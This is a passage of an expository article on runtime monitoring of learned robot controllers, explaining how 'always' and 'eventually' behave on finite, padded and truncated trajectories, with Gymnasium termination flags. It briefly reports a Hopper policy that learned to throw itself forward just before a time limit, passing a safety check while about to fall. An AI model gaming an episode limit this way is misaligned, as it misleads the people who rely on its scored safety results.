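# Always and Eventually on Finite Trajectories: Safety Monitoring of Learned Controllers

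## The controller, the recorded trajectory and the formulas

Runtime verification checks a system's actual runs against a requirement written in a formal language. A program called the monitor reads the states that the system passes through and returns a verdict. Computer scientists developed the method as a lightweight alternative to exhaustive proof. Roboticists now use it on learned controllers, for which exhaustive proof is mostly infeasible.

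Safety requirements for such controllers rely heavily on the words "always" and "eventually". For example, a robot should *always* keep its distance from obstacles and *eventually* arrive. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, gives these words exact meanings as the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"). These definitions assume a run that never ends, but a monitor has only a finite log, which often ends because a timer ran out. Much of the difficulty in writing a monitor or judging its verdicts comes from this mismatch.

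### A policy, an episode and eight states

A controller picks a system's actions. In a learned controller, the rule for picking them, called the policy, comes from training and is usually a neural network. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for regulators who must judge a robot without access to its software, describes the control loop with two equations. The policy π maps the current state to a control input, u_t = π(x_t), and the dynamics f of the robot and its surroundings produce the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). From a starting state x_0, the loop generates a trajectory, or trace, x_0, x_1, ..., x_T.

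That is a simplification, since a real robot rarely has access to the full state. The policy in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) takes camera images and the robot's measurements of its own body, and returns a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence before the policy receives a new observation.

One trajectory covers one episode, a single attempt at the task. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook in that field, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. In the book, an episode ends when the system reaches a terminal state. Experimenters also stop episodes at a time limit, when the robot may still be partway through the task.

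A neural policy controls a delivery robot. The robot logs one state per second, numbered from 0 to 7, and a time limit stops the episode after state 7. The log contains the robot's clearance (its distance to the nearest obstacle) and enough information to determine whether each of four statements is true or false.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
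| safe | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| goal | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| dock | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| low battery | false | false | false | false | false | true | false | false |

"Safe" means a clearance of at least 0.3 metres. "Goal" means the robot is at its delivery point, and "dock" means it is at its charging station.

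Statements of this kind are atomic propositions, the simplest yes-or-no observations about a single state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. State 5 has the label {safe, low battery}, and every other state has the label {safe}. An LTL formula applies only to this sequence of labels, not to the rest of the log. State 4, where the clearance is 0.4 metres, ten centimetres above the threshold, has the same label as state 0, where the clearance is 1.2 metres.

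Much of the judgement in a monitor is made during labelling, before any logic is applied. If the range sensor misses a glass door, the proposition "safe" is labelled true one second before the crash, and no choice of formula can correct that. For a robot arm, the propositions may be on(cup, tray) or closed(drawer), for example, which someone has to extract from camera images. Manganaris and colleagues cite some learning methods that work with probabilities instead of assuming exact labels.

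### Why the monitor stands outside

A proof that the policy keeps its distance in every possible run would settle the question for as long as the model behind the proof matched the real robot. Most learned policies have no such proof. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues describes a trade-off. Methods that can handle nearly any temporal requirement need a discrete model of the robot's surroundings, and the size of such models grows very rapidly. Methods that scale better prove only that the system reaches one region while avoiding another, stays behind a barrier, or settles near an equilibrium.

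Network size is a separate obstacle. Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach, and this set becomes looser as the network grows. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. The paper instead verifies a small tracking controller that follows the large planner's path.

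Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report significant improvements over earlier solvers from analysing the network and the dynamics together, but they still name scalability as the central obstacle. Their proofs also cover only a fixed number of time steps. This limit is common because approximation errors compound from step to step, as *Vancomycert* (2026) explains. Barrier certificates avoid it by using a barrier function, a mathematical function whose existence shows that a system which starts in a safe set never leaves it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the network together with a related kind of certificate, so the trained controller has a guarantee. Some learned controllers therefore have proofs, but the people who write monitors usually have to work with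 controllers that don't.

Monitoring cannot replace the missing proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical use requires, and monitoring has the same limitation because it judges only runs that took place. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast monitoring with model checking. Model checking examines all runs of a precise model of the system and either confirms the requirement or finds a run that breaks it. Monitoring checks whether one run belongs to the set of runs that the formula allows. For most logics this is a far easier computation, and it needs no model, so it works on a black box, but the verdict covers only that run. When Sakano and colleagues ran one trained driving policy 100 times in a video game with the same track and goal,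 each run had a different sequence of actions because the policy picks its actions partly at random.

Even for that one run, the monitor has limited information, because a log usually contains selected variables and not the full state of the system. If a finite-state system returns to exactly the same state, it can repeat the loop in between forever, and some model checkers use this to draw conclusions about infinite runs from finite ones. Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot draw such conclusions from a partial log. In the robot's log, states 1 and 7 look identical, with a clearance of 0.9 metres and the label {safe}, but the robot may be in a different corridor, heading the other way, with a different obstacle 0.9 metres away. The log therefore doesn't support the inference that states 2 to 7 would repeat.

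A monitor can run during the episode or afterwards, and the formula means the same thing in both cases. Online monitoring processes each state as it arrives, so someone can still halt the robot or hand control to a person. Because the monitor shares the running system's time and memory, it must use little of either and update its verdict from each new state without reprocessing the whole history. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, works step by step in this way and also condenses each episode into a single safety verdict. It does not count a violation against the policy if the violation was already present before the policy first engaged an object. Offline monitoring works through a stored log. It comes too late to prevent anything in that episode, but it has all the states at once and, if the log records it, the reason the episode ended. An online monitor at state 3 of the robot's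 run has four labels, while an offline monitor has all eight and the entry about the time limit.

### What the formulas mean

LTL builds its formulas from a few pieces. In the version that Bauer and colleagues use, a formula φ has one of these forms:

`φ ::= true | p | not φ | φ or φ | X φ | φ U φ`

Here p is any atomic proposition, X stands for "next" and U for "until". "And" and "implies" are defined using "not" and "or", as in ordinary logic.

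The meaning of a formula is relative to an infinite trace of labels a_0, a_1, a_2, … and to a position i on it:

- "true" holds at every position.
- p holds at i if p belongs to the label a_i.
- not φ holds at i if φ does not hold at i.
- φ or ψ holds at i if at least one of the two holds at i.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if there is a position k ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k.

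The trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. For the delivery robot, X means "at the next recorded state", which is one second later.

Under the clause for U, "safe U goal" requires the robot to reach its goal, so a robot that stays safe but never arrives violates the formula. The robot must be safe at every state before arrival, but it need not be safe on arrival or afterwards. If the robot starts at the goal, the formula holds with k = 0, since there are no earlier states to check.

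The clause for "until" is also better taken from the formal definition than from a paraphrase. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a much-used reference for the finite-trace version of the logic, defines it correctly, with φ holding until ψ does. But the informal sentence a few lines earlier swaps the two arguments, so that the first must hold at some future instant and the second until then. A monitor built from that sentence would never report a violation by our robot. "Safe U goal" would require a safe state at some point with "goal" true until then, and since state 0 is already safe, the formula would be satisfied at once.

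F and G are abbreviations. F p stands for true U p. Because "true" holds at every position, U's condition on the earlier positions is always met, so F p holds at i if p holds at some position k ≥ i. If the arguments of U were swapped, F p would be true of every trace. G p stands for not F not p. F not p holds at i if p fails at some position k ≥ i, so G p holds at i if p holds at every k ≥ i. Both operators include the current position, so a robot that is at its goal now satisfies F goal now. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) starts from "and" instead of "or" and defines G through a further operator, "release", but its formulas have the same meanings.

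The operators can be nested, so "Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually gets to the dock" becomes G (low battery implies F dock). The part in brackets holds automatically at positions where the battery is fine. At state 5, where the battery is low, it requires a position k ≥ 5 with "dock" true. G F dock is a stronger condition because it requires a visit to the dock at or after every position, so the visits never stop.

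Leaving out brackets can also change what a formula means. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. They write this requirement in symbols, without brackets, as "always busy implies not in the room". By the usual convention, G ("always") binds more tightly than "implies", so the formula constrains the robot only if the room is busy forever, and then only at the first state. The formula that matches their description is G (busy implies not in the room).

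### The question the episode raises

Was "always safe" satisfied in the delivery robot's episode, and was "eventually goal" violated?

Under the definitions, the log doesn't settle either question, although a reader glancing at the table would answer yes to both. Whether G safe is true depends also on positions 8, 9, 10 and all the rest, where the log has no labels. Two runs that begin with the same eight labels can differ on both formulas. If the robot stood still from state 8 onwards, safe and nowhere near its goal, G safe is true of the whole run and F goal is false. If it instead reached the goal at state 8 and scraped a doorpost at state 9, G safe is false and F goal is true.

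The infinite trace is an idealisation, since no robot runs forever. De Giacomo and Vardi instead treat the last state of a finite trace as the real end, and every formula is either true or false. Amjad and colleagues consider this unsuitable for monitoring, where the observation is finite but the behaviour continues. They keep the infinite reading and accept that some finite logs leave a formula undecided. Which reading fits an episode depends on whether the run had ended when the recording stopped. The table would look the same if the delivery robot had finished its job at state 7 and switched itself off, and only the separate entry about the time limit rules that out.

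## Always and eventually on an episode that has finished

Suppose the delivery robot finished its job at state 7 and switched itself off. Its eight states are then a completed trace, since nothing that matters to the requirements can happen afterwards. G safe is now definitely true, and F goal is definitely false.

The logic for completed traces is LTLf (LTL on finite traces). It has the same formulas as LTL, and they mean what a reader would expect, except in some cases at the last state.

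### The operators on a finite trace

A completed trace has labels a_0, a_1, …, a_n and contains at least one state. For the robot, n is 7. Atomic propositions, "not" and "or" keep their LTL meanings, but the temporal operators have to stop at n, and "next" splits into a strong form, X, and a weak form, N. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, give the clauses as follows:

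- X φ holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- N φ holds at i if i = n or φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i under the same condition as in LTL, except that the position k at which ψ holds can be no later than n.

F and G abbreviate the same formulas as in LTL. With p_j for "p holds at state j", they come to:

`F p at i:  p_i or p_(i+1) or ... or p_n`

`G p at i:  p_i and p_(i+1) and ... and p_n`

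"Always" (G) is a conjunction over the remaining states, and "eventually" (F) is a disjunction over them. A conjunction is false exactly when at least one of its terms is false, so "not G safe" and "F not safe" have the same verdict on every completed trace. The two operators are therefore duals, and a monitor needs code for only one of them.

For the robot, G safe is true because it joins eight true terms with "and", and F goal is false because it joins eight false terms with "or". G (low battery implies F dock) is also false, because the battery is low at state 5 and the robot isn't at the dock in state 5, 6 or 7.

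A monitor with the whole log can compute any such verdict backwards, using rules that relate each state to the one after it:

- F φ is equivalent to φ or X F φ.
- G φ is equivalent to φ and N G φ.
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ or (φ and X (φ U ψ)).

At the last state, X F φ is false and N G φ is true, so F φ and G φ both reduce to φ. This is why "eventually" needs the strong next, X, and "always" needs the weak next, N. If the rule for "always" used the strong next, G safe would be false on every finite trace.

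Take a different robot whose finished episode has six states. Its battery runs low at state 1, it docks at state 3, and the battery runs low again at state 4. The monitor fills in each row from right to left, starting with the innermost formula:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low battery | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| dock | false | false | false | true | false | false |
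| F dock | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| low battery implies F dock | true | true | true | true | false | true |
| G (low battery implies F dock) | false | false | false | false | false | true |

The verdict on the episode is the entry in the bottom row at state 0, which is false. It is false because nobody charged the robot after the warning at state 4, as the fourth row shows.

### Next at the last state

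On an infinite trace, "not X p" and "X not p" are equivalent, because every state has exactly one next state and p is either true or false in it. On a finite trace they are not equivalent, because the last state has no next state. The delivery robot's log ends at state 7, so "X safe" is false there and "not X safe" is true. "X not safe" is also false, because it too requires a state 8. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) gives the simplest example: "not X true" holds only at the last state, while "X not true" never holds. LTLf defines the proposition "last" as "not X true".

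Moving a negation past "next" requires switching operators. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives the rule that "not N p" is equivalent to "X not p", and by the same reasoning "not X p" is equivalent to "N not p". Software that simplifies formulas by the ordinary LTL rules can therefore change the verdict on a finished episode.

Using the wrong "next" can also make a robot fail the check when it has done nothing wrong. Someone might write "a safe state is always followed by a safe state" as G (safe implies X safe). This formula is false on the delivery robot's log, although all eight states are safe, because state 7 is safe and has no successor. The formula is false on every finite trace that ends in a safe state. G (safe implies N safe) has the intended meaning and is true on the log.

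### A log with no states

If the recorder crashes before the first state, the log is empty. Weinhuber and colleagues define LTLf only for traces with at least one state, so no formula has a verdict on this log. A program that loops over the states will return one anyway. Python's `all` and `any` follow the usual convention that a conjunction with no terms is true and a disjunction with no terms is false, so a program that uses them will pass G safe and fail F goal.

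The same thing happens in a monitor that matches logs against regular expressions. De Giacomo and Vardi give φ\* (any number of φ-states in a row) as the counterpart of G φ, and "any states, then a φ-state, then any states" as the counterpart of F φ. But φ\* also matches the empty sequence. On every non-empty trace G φ implies F φ, so a log that passes "always safe" and fails "eventually safe" must be empty. Neither verdict is evidence about the robot, and a monitor should report the log as missing data. Otherwise empty logs from crashed recordings will raise the pass rate for safety.

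### "Again and again" on a finite trace

An operator might require the robot to return to its charger again and again, which is G F dock in LTL. On a completed trace, however, G F dock and F G dock are each true exactly when the robot is at the dock in the last state.

G F p means that for every position i up to n, p holds at some position k with i ≤ k ≤ n. When i is n, k must also be n, so p must hold at the last state. Conversely, if p holds at the last state, then k = n works for every i.

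F G p holds if, for some position i, p holds at every position from i to n. This stretch always includes n, so again p must hold at the last state. Conversely, if p holds at the last state, then F G p holds, because we can take i = n.

De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly inside each other is never meaningful in LTLf. Their proof doesn't apply to infinite traces, because those have no last state. On an infinite trace, G F dock still means that the robot visits the dock infinitely often, whereas F G dock means that from some point on it stays there.

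In one finished episode of eight states, a robot docks at states 1, 3 and 5 and is back on the road at state 7. In another of the same length, a robot wanders for seven states and first reaches the dock at state 7. A monitor for G F dock fails the first robot, which kept returning, and passes the second, which arrived once, because only the second is at the dock when recording stops.

Two such requirements together can be impossible to satisfy. If the robot has to return repeatedly to both the dock and its delivery point, G F dock and G F goal require it to be in both places at the last state, so every finished episode violates at least one of them. Bauer and Haslum (2010) make the same point in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* with G F p and G F not p. In LTL, a trace that alternates forever between p and not p satisfies both requirements, but a trace that stops changing cannot.

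The collapse also affects longer formulas. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) considers the requirement that every reviewer reaches a moment after which all the submissions they review are eventually evaluated. On finite traces, this is equivalent to requiring that all those submissions have their evaluations at the last moment of the trace.

G (low battery implies F dock) does not collapse in this way. The implication exempts every state without a warning, so the robot must be at the dock in the last state only if the battery is low in that state. On a completed trace, the formula is true if there were no warnings, or if the robot was at the dock at or after the last warning. One visit can therefore satisfy the requirement for any number of earlier warnings. G (low battery implies X (not low battery U dock)) requires a separate visit for each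 warning, provided that each warning lasts for only one state. A warning that stayed on for two states before the robot docked would count as a violation.

But even conditional requirements collapse if they form a circle. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give an example that fits a hospital robot that shuttles between a ward and a pharmacy:

`F ward and G (ward implies F pharmacy) and G (pharmacy implies F ward) and G (not ward or not pharmacy)`

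In LTL, a robot that shuttles endlessly between the ward and the pharmacy satisfies this formula, but no finite trace does. A finite trace has a last state at which the robot is in either place. If it is in the ward at that state, it must be in the pharmacy then or later. It visits neither place later, so it would have to be in both at once, which the final clause forbids.

If "again and again" means at least two separate visits, the operator can instead write F (dock and F (not dock and F dock)). The robot that docked at states 1, 3 and 5 satisfies this formula, and the robot that arrived late does not. To limit the time between visits, the formula needs a deadline. LTLf cannot express some regular patterns, such as "at the dock in every second state, whatever happens in between". For these, De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, a richer logic that adds regular expressions. They show that checking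 whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class for LDLf as for LTLf.

If the operator does mean endless visits, the requirement concerns infinite runs. Weinhuber and colleagues work with LTLf+, a logic that applies an LTLf formula to the finite prefixes of an infinite trace. The LTLf formula F (last and dock) is true of a prefix that ends at the dock. G F dock then requires that infinitely many prefixes satisfy this formula, and F G dock requires that all but finitely many do. The two requirements are distinct again, but a finite log is not enough to decide either.

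### Making a finished trace infinite by repeating its last state

Many tools for temporal logic accept only infinite traces. They often translate a formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. De Giacomo and colleagues show that running this machine on a finite log and checking whether it stops in an accepting state can give the wrong answer, and they quote planning papers that recommend this method. For example, the machine for the ward-and-pharmacy formula has accepting states that a finite log can reach, although no finite log satisfies the formula.

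A sounder approach is to extend the log and leave the tool unchanged. Bauer and Haslum examine the extension most common in planning, which repeats the last state forever. It matches the usual planning assumption that only the plan's actions change the world. In the extended log, the delivery robot would stay where it stopped, 0.9 metres from the nearest obstacle.

They show that this extension preserves the LTLf verdict of every formula without a "next" operator. That is, if u is the completed trace and w is its infinite extension, then for every position i of u, such a formula holds at i in u under LTLf exactly when it holds at i in w under LTL.

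The proof rests on one observation. From position n onwards, w consists of a single label repeated forever, so what follows looks the same from position n as from any later position. A formula therefore has the same truth value at n and at every position after it. The rest is an induction on how the formula is built, which assumes the claim for the parts and derives it for the whole:

- **An atomic proposition** has the same truth value at i in both traces, because the labels are the same.
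- **"Not φ" and "φ or ψ"** depend only on the values of φ and ψ at i, and u and w agree on those by assumption.
- **φ U ψ, from u to w:** if the formula holds at i on u, then ψ holds at some k ≤ n and φ holds at every position from i up to k. By assumption the same is true on w, so the formula holds there.
- **φ U ψ, from w to u:** if the formula holds at i on w, let k be the first position from i onwards at which ψ holds. If k were greater than n, then by the observation ψ would already hold at n, which comes earlier. So k is at most n, and by assumption ψ holds at k and φ before it on u as well.

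F and G are abbreviations built from "until" and "not", so the proof covers them too.

The step from u to w in Bauer and Haslum's own proof relies on the claim that an "until" formula that is true of the finished trace stays true whatever states follow. This claim is too strong for nested formulas. For example, F G safe is true of the delivery robot's log but false if every later state is unsafe. The result still holds, because the proof only has to cover the trace continued by repeating its last state.

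The extension can change the verdict on a formula that contains X. G (safe implies X safe) is false on the finished log because state 7 has no successor. In the extension, state 7 has a successor with the same label, so the formula is true.

Repeating the last state does have an advantage over LTLf. Bauer and Haslum prove that formulas equivalent in ordinary LTL then have the same verdict, so the usual simplification rules are safe again, including the one that swaps "not" and X.

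### Making it infinite with an "end" symbol

Repeating the last state is less natural when the propositions stand for actions. A robot whose last act was to open its gripper would then open it at every later step. For actions, De Giacomo and colleagues prefer a different extension, which they trace to work on business processes. A new proposition, "end", becomes true after the last state and stays true forever, while every other proposition is false from then on. Earlier authors had assumed that this extension preserved the meaning of formulas, but De Giacomo and colleagues show that it does so only for some.

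Suppose the delivery robot's labelling also includes the proposition "collision", which is true whenever the clearance is below 0.3 metres. In every recorded state, "collision" is the opposite of "safe", so "always safe" and "never a collision" are the same requirement, and the finished log satisfies both. After padding, state 8 has the label {end}, so "safe" and "collision" are both false there. This makes G safe false, while G not collision is still true.

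No physical state could have that label, since the robot is either closer than 0.3 metres or it isn't. With the padding, the two words are no longer opposites, so the verdict depends on which one the engineer chose. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2019) state in *Do You Need Infinite Time?* that, for any atomic proposition P, the padding preserves F P and G not P, but not F not P or G P. A violation detector written as F not safe would therefore raise an alarm on every finished episode.

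The delivery robot's log shows how the two extensions compare. On the infinite traces, N means the same as X.

| Formula | Finished log | Last state repeated | "End" appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | true | true | **false** |
| G not collision | true | true | true |
| F goal | false | false | false |
| F not safe | false | false | **true** |
| G (low battery implies F dock) | false | false | false |
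| G F safe | true | true | **false** |
| G (safe implies X safe) | false | **true** | false |
| G (safe implies N safe) | true | true | **false** |

Bold entries differ from the LTLf verdict.

De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula φ insensitive to infiniteness if the padding never changes its verdict. That is, for every finite trace in which "end" is false throughout, φ holds on that trace under LTLf if and only if it holds on the padded trace under LTL. A formula is sensitive if the two verdicts differ on even one log, as they do for G safe on the delivery robot's log.

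To test a formula without trying out logs, the paper first defines a translation f that gives the right verdict on padded traces for every formula. It leaves atomic propositions, "not" and "and" as they are and builds the end of the trace into the temporal operators:

- f(X φ) = X (f(φ) and not end)
- f(N φ) = X (f(φ) or end)
- f(φ U ψ) = f(φ) U (f(ψ) and not end)
- f(F φ) = F (f(φ) and not end)
- f(G φ) = G (f(φ) or end)

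The formula φ is insensitive exactly if the following LTL formula is valid, which means true on every infinite trace:

`(F end and G (end implies X end) and G (end implies all other propositions are false)) implies (φ iff f(φ))`

The part before the main "implies" is true only of padded traces. On those traces, f(φ) always has the LTLf verdict, so the test checks whether the untranslated φ has that verdict too. Any LTL reasoner can run the test. G safe translates to G (safe or end). The translation is true on the padded robot log, but G safe is false, so the test fails. F goal translates to F (goal and not end). Since "goal" is false whenever "end" is true, adding "and not end" changes nothing, and the test succeeds.

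An engineer who has to use this padding can apply f to every formula without running the test. The test is useful when formulas already exist in a tool that pads its traces. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if two formulas are insensitive, so are their negations and their conjunction. Temporal operators may not preserve insensitivity. For example, G safe is sensitive even though "safe" is insensitive.

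### The eighteen process patterns

De Giacomo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to check the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language that describes business processes by constraints on their tasks. The patterns include "task a happens at least once", "every a has a b after it" and "b happens only after a". Of the 18 patterns, 17 were insensitive to the padding, which may explain why the confusion between finite and infinite traces had gone unnoticed for so long.

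That result gives little reassurance about robot monitoring. Process patterns mostly concern whether tasks happen, and none of the 18 requires a proposition to stay true throughout, as G safe does. The paper identifies G a, a DECLARE constraint outside the standard list, as one that the padding breaks.

The one exception they found, negation chain succession, is meant to keep tasks a and b from directly following each other. The paper writes it as G (a iff X not b) and explains that a cannot be the last task on a finite trace, because the strong next requires a successor. This explanation is right if "implies" replaces "iff". On a trace with the single task a, G (a implies X not b) is false under LTLf and true after padding. For a robot, a might be "opens the gripper" and b "starts driving". An episode that properly ends with the gripper opening would then fail G (a implies X not b). G (a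 implies N not b) avoids this problem and gives the same verdict with and without padding.

The formula with "iff" is also sensitive, but for another reason. On a trace consisting of the single task b, both sides are false under LTLf, so the formula is true. After padding, "X not b" becomes true while a stays false, so the formula is false. The paper proposes replacing X with N and keeping "iff", but this doesn't help because the padded part of the trace still violates the formula. The "iff" is also far stronger than the description of the pattern, since it requires a b after every state without an a.

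The count of 17 looks too high as well. Alternate precedence requires an a before every b, with no other b in between, and the paper writes it as

`(not b W a) and G (b implies X (not b W a))`

Here "not b W a" means that b stays false until a happens, or forever if a never does. A trace with a followed by b meets the description. Under LTLf the formula is false on this trace, because b is the last task and the strong next fails there. After padding, the formula is true because b never happens again. This pattern is therefore sensitive by the paper's definition, and so is alternate succession, which contains the same clause and fails on the same trace. The paper's sample NuSMV code applies "not end" to the current state, whereas the translation f applies it to the next one. If the code for the other patterns has the same error, running NuSMV would not have revealed the difference. As printed,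 15 of the 18 formulas are insensitive. Replacing X with N in the clause that begins "b implies" repairs both alternate patterns.

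## Scoring an episode that was cut off

A time limit stopped the episode at state 7, before the delivery robot's job was done. Without the limit, the robot would have kept driving. Whether the verdicts for completed traces apply to such a log depends on why the episode ended, which the log records separately from the labels.

### Why the episode ended

Completeness depends on the property. The same ending can complete the trace for one requirement and leave it open for another.

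Suppose an episode ends because the robot has completed its task of delivering a parcel. The trace is complete for "reach the delivery point on this job" and "keep clear of obstacles on this job", but not for "after a delivery, the robot eventually returns to its dock", or G (goal implies F dock). Every successful episode stops at the goal, so its log cannot contain the return trip, and a monitor that treats the log as complete will report a violation of this property.

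Simulators often stop at a crash. By then G safe is false, and no later state could change that, so the reason for the ending doesn't matter for G safe. It does matter for a requirement about what follows a crash, such as "After a collision, the robot eventually cuts power to its motors", or G (collision implies F motors off). The collision triggers this requirement in the same state where the simulator stops. If the motors are still running in that state, the completed-trace verdict is false. But the controller never had a next step in which to switch them off, so the trace is truncated for this property.

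A time limit normally truncates the trace too, unless the requirement itself sets the deadline. If the robot had to deliver its parcel by state 7, nothing after state 7 matters, so a log that reaches state 7 without a delivery is complete for that requirement, and the robot missed the deadline.

When a person takes over the controls, the policy's run ends even though the robot keeps going. In the control loop, the action picked in state t produces state t + 1. If the person's first command replaces the policy's action in state 5, states 0 to 5 belong to the policy's run, and state 6 is the first that the person influenced. A monitor that evaluates the policy should treat the trace as truncated after state 5, even if the person then steers the robot to its goal at state 9. A monitor that evaluates the robot and its operator together can use the whole log.

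A safety filter is a program that replaces individual actions that it classifies as dangerous. Its interventions are easier to miss than a takeover, because the policy regains control at the next step and the episode continues. A verdict on G safe from a log with such interventions is evidence about the policy and the filter together. For a verdict on the policy alone, the trace stops at the first state in which the filter replaced an action. The log must therefore record at every step who or what chose the action.

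If the recorder fails while the robot drives on, the trace is truncated for every property that the recorded states haven't settled. A recorder that fails and then recovers leaves a gap in the middle. In *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths*, Fisman and Kugler (2018) explore how to interpret temporal formulas on such traces, which they call segmentally broken. An unsafe state on either side of the gap still refutes G safe, and a visit to the goal on either side still confirms F goal. Without such a state, the corresponding formula stays open, even if the episode ended properly. Renumbering the states to close the gap would make things worse, because X would then connect two states that weren't consecutive.

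### Termination and truncation in reinforcement learning

People who train controllers face the same question for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards, and many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the rewards that the policy can expect from there on. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target. With r for the reward, s' for the new state, v for the current estimate and γ for a factor that makes later rewards count for less, the target is:

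`r              if the task itself ended the episode`

`r + γ v(s')    otherwise, including at a time limit`

The term γ v(s') drops out at a real ending because no further rewards can follow. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) keep the term at a timeout when the task has no natural time limit, and describe treating such a timeout as an ending as a common mistake. They tested both methods on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move subtracted one point and an episode lasted at most three steps. The agent that treated timeouts as endings always headed for the nearest goal. Keeping the term at timeouts led the agent to learn to head for the goal worth 50 points. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same correction produced a policy that could hop for at least a million steps after training in 200-step episodes.

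If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the policy the remaining time as an input. When they did this in Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the policy learned to throw the robot forward just before time ran out, to gain a little extra distance. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The simulation ends an episode early if the robot's height drops below 0.7 metres, so an episode that reaches the limit has no such state in its log. A monitor for "always above 0.7 metres" therefore passes the episode, even though the robot was about to fall.

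*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a similar case in which a car must complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line ends the task, a crash just beyond it doesn't affect the policy's reward. This is correct for rewards, but a safety requirement for a real car would still apply past the finish line.

Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, reports the two kinds of ending with separate flags after every step. According to its reference page, Farama Foundation's *Env*, `terminated` is true if the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, good or bad, and `truncated` is true if a condition outside the task, typically a time limit, has stopped the episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for training on graphics processors and similar hardware, also has both flags, as do recent versions of the older library Gymnax.

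All four combinations of `terminated` and `truncated` can occur in the last entry of a log. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty battery sets `terminated` and a step limit independently sets `truncated`. If the battery runs out on the last permitted step, both are true, and a monitor should treat the episode as ended by the task. If both are false, the environment was still running when the log stopped, which suggests that the recording was lost or someone killed the program.

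Even with both the `terminated` and `truncated` flags, whoever writes a monitor must still decide whether to treat a trajectory as complete. The crash that leaves "eventually cuts power" open sets `terminated`. When a robot leaves its permitted area, the environment may set only `truncated`, since Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists going out of bounds as an external condition, although leaving the area may itself violate a safety requirement. Reinforcement learning usually models termination as a final state that repeats forever with zero reward. That convention fixes the rewards after the end, but not whether "safe" or "dock" is true there.

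### What a single "done" flag loses

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned one flag called `done`. It could mean that the agent had solved the task, that time had run out, or that the physics simulation had entered an invalid state. Suppose 60 of 100 test episodes reach the goal, 25 end in a crash that disables the robot, and 15 run out of time. All 100 logs end with `done = true`. A monitor for F goal that treats every episode as complete will report 40 failures. If the logs also record why each episode ended, the monitor can report 25 failures and 15 undecided episodes.

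Gym recorded timeouts under the key `TimeLimit.truncated` in a dictionary of extra information, but few people looked there. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains the change to two flags, reports that most users had treated termination and truncation as identical. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. The developers rejected designs that would have kept old code running, because that code would have continued to ignore truncation without raising an error.

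The extra key can make some old logs usable, but logs from converted environments need more care. The Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* suggests that, in most cases, developers can rename `done` to `terminated` and set `truncated` to false. The guide makes an exception for environments with their own truncation rules. If a developer overlooked this exception, the environment will report its timeouts as terminations.

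Automatic resets can also corrupt the last recorded state. When an episode ends in *Jaxnasium*, the environment resets and returns the first observation of the next episode, and it puts the final observation of the old one in the extra information. A recorder that saves only the returned observations therefore replaces the final state with the next episode's first state. If the delivery robot hit a wall at state 7, the log would have a starting state with plenty of clearance in that position, and G safe would pass.

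### Three rules for a truncated trace

Once a trace is known to be truncated for some property, the monitor needs a rule for formulas that the recorded states leave undecided. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) defines three such rules for chip designers, who test by simulation and have to stop each run at some point. The weak view passes an undecided formula, and the strong view fails it. The neutral view treats the trace as complete, so it gives the LTLf verdict.

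To define "in doubt" exactly, the paper lets positions run past the end of the log. Past the end, every formula holds weakly and no formula holds strongly. At recorded states, an atomic proposition has its ordinary value in all three views. The remaining clauses are:

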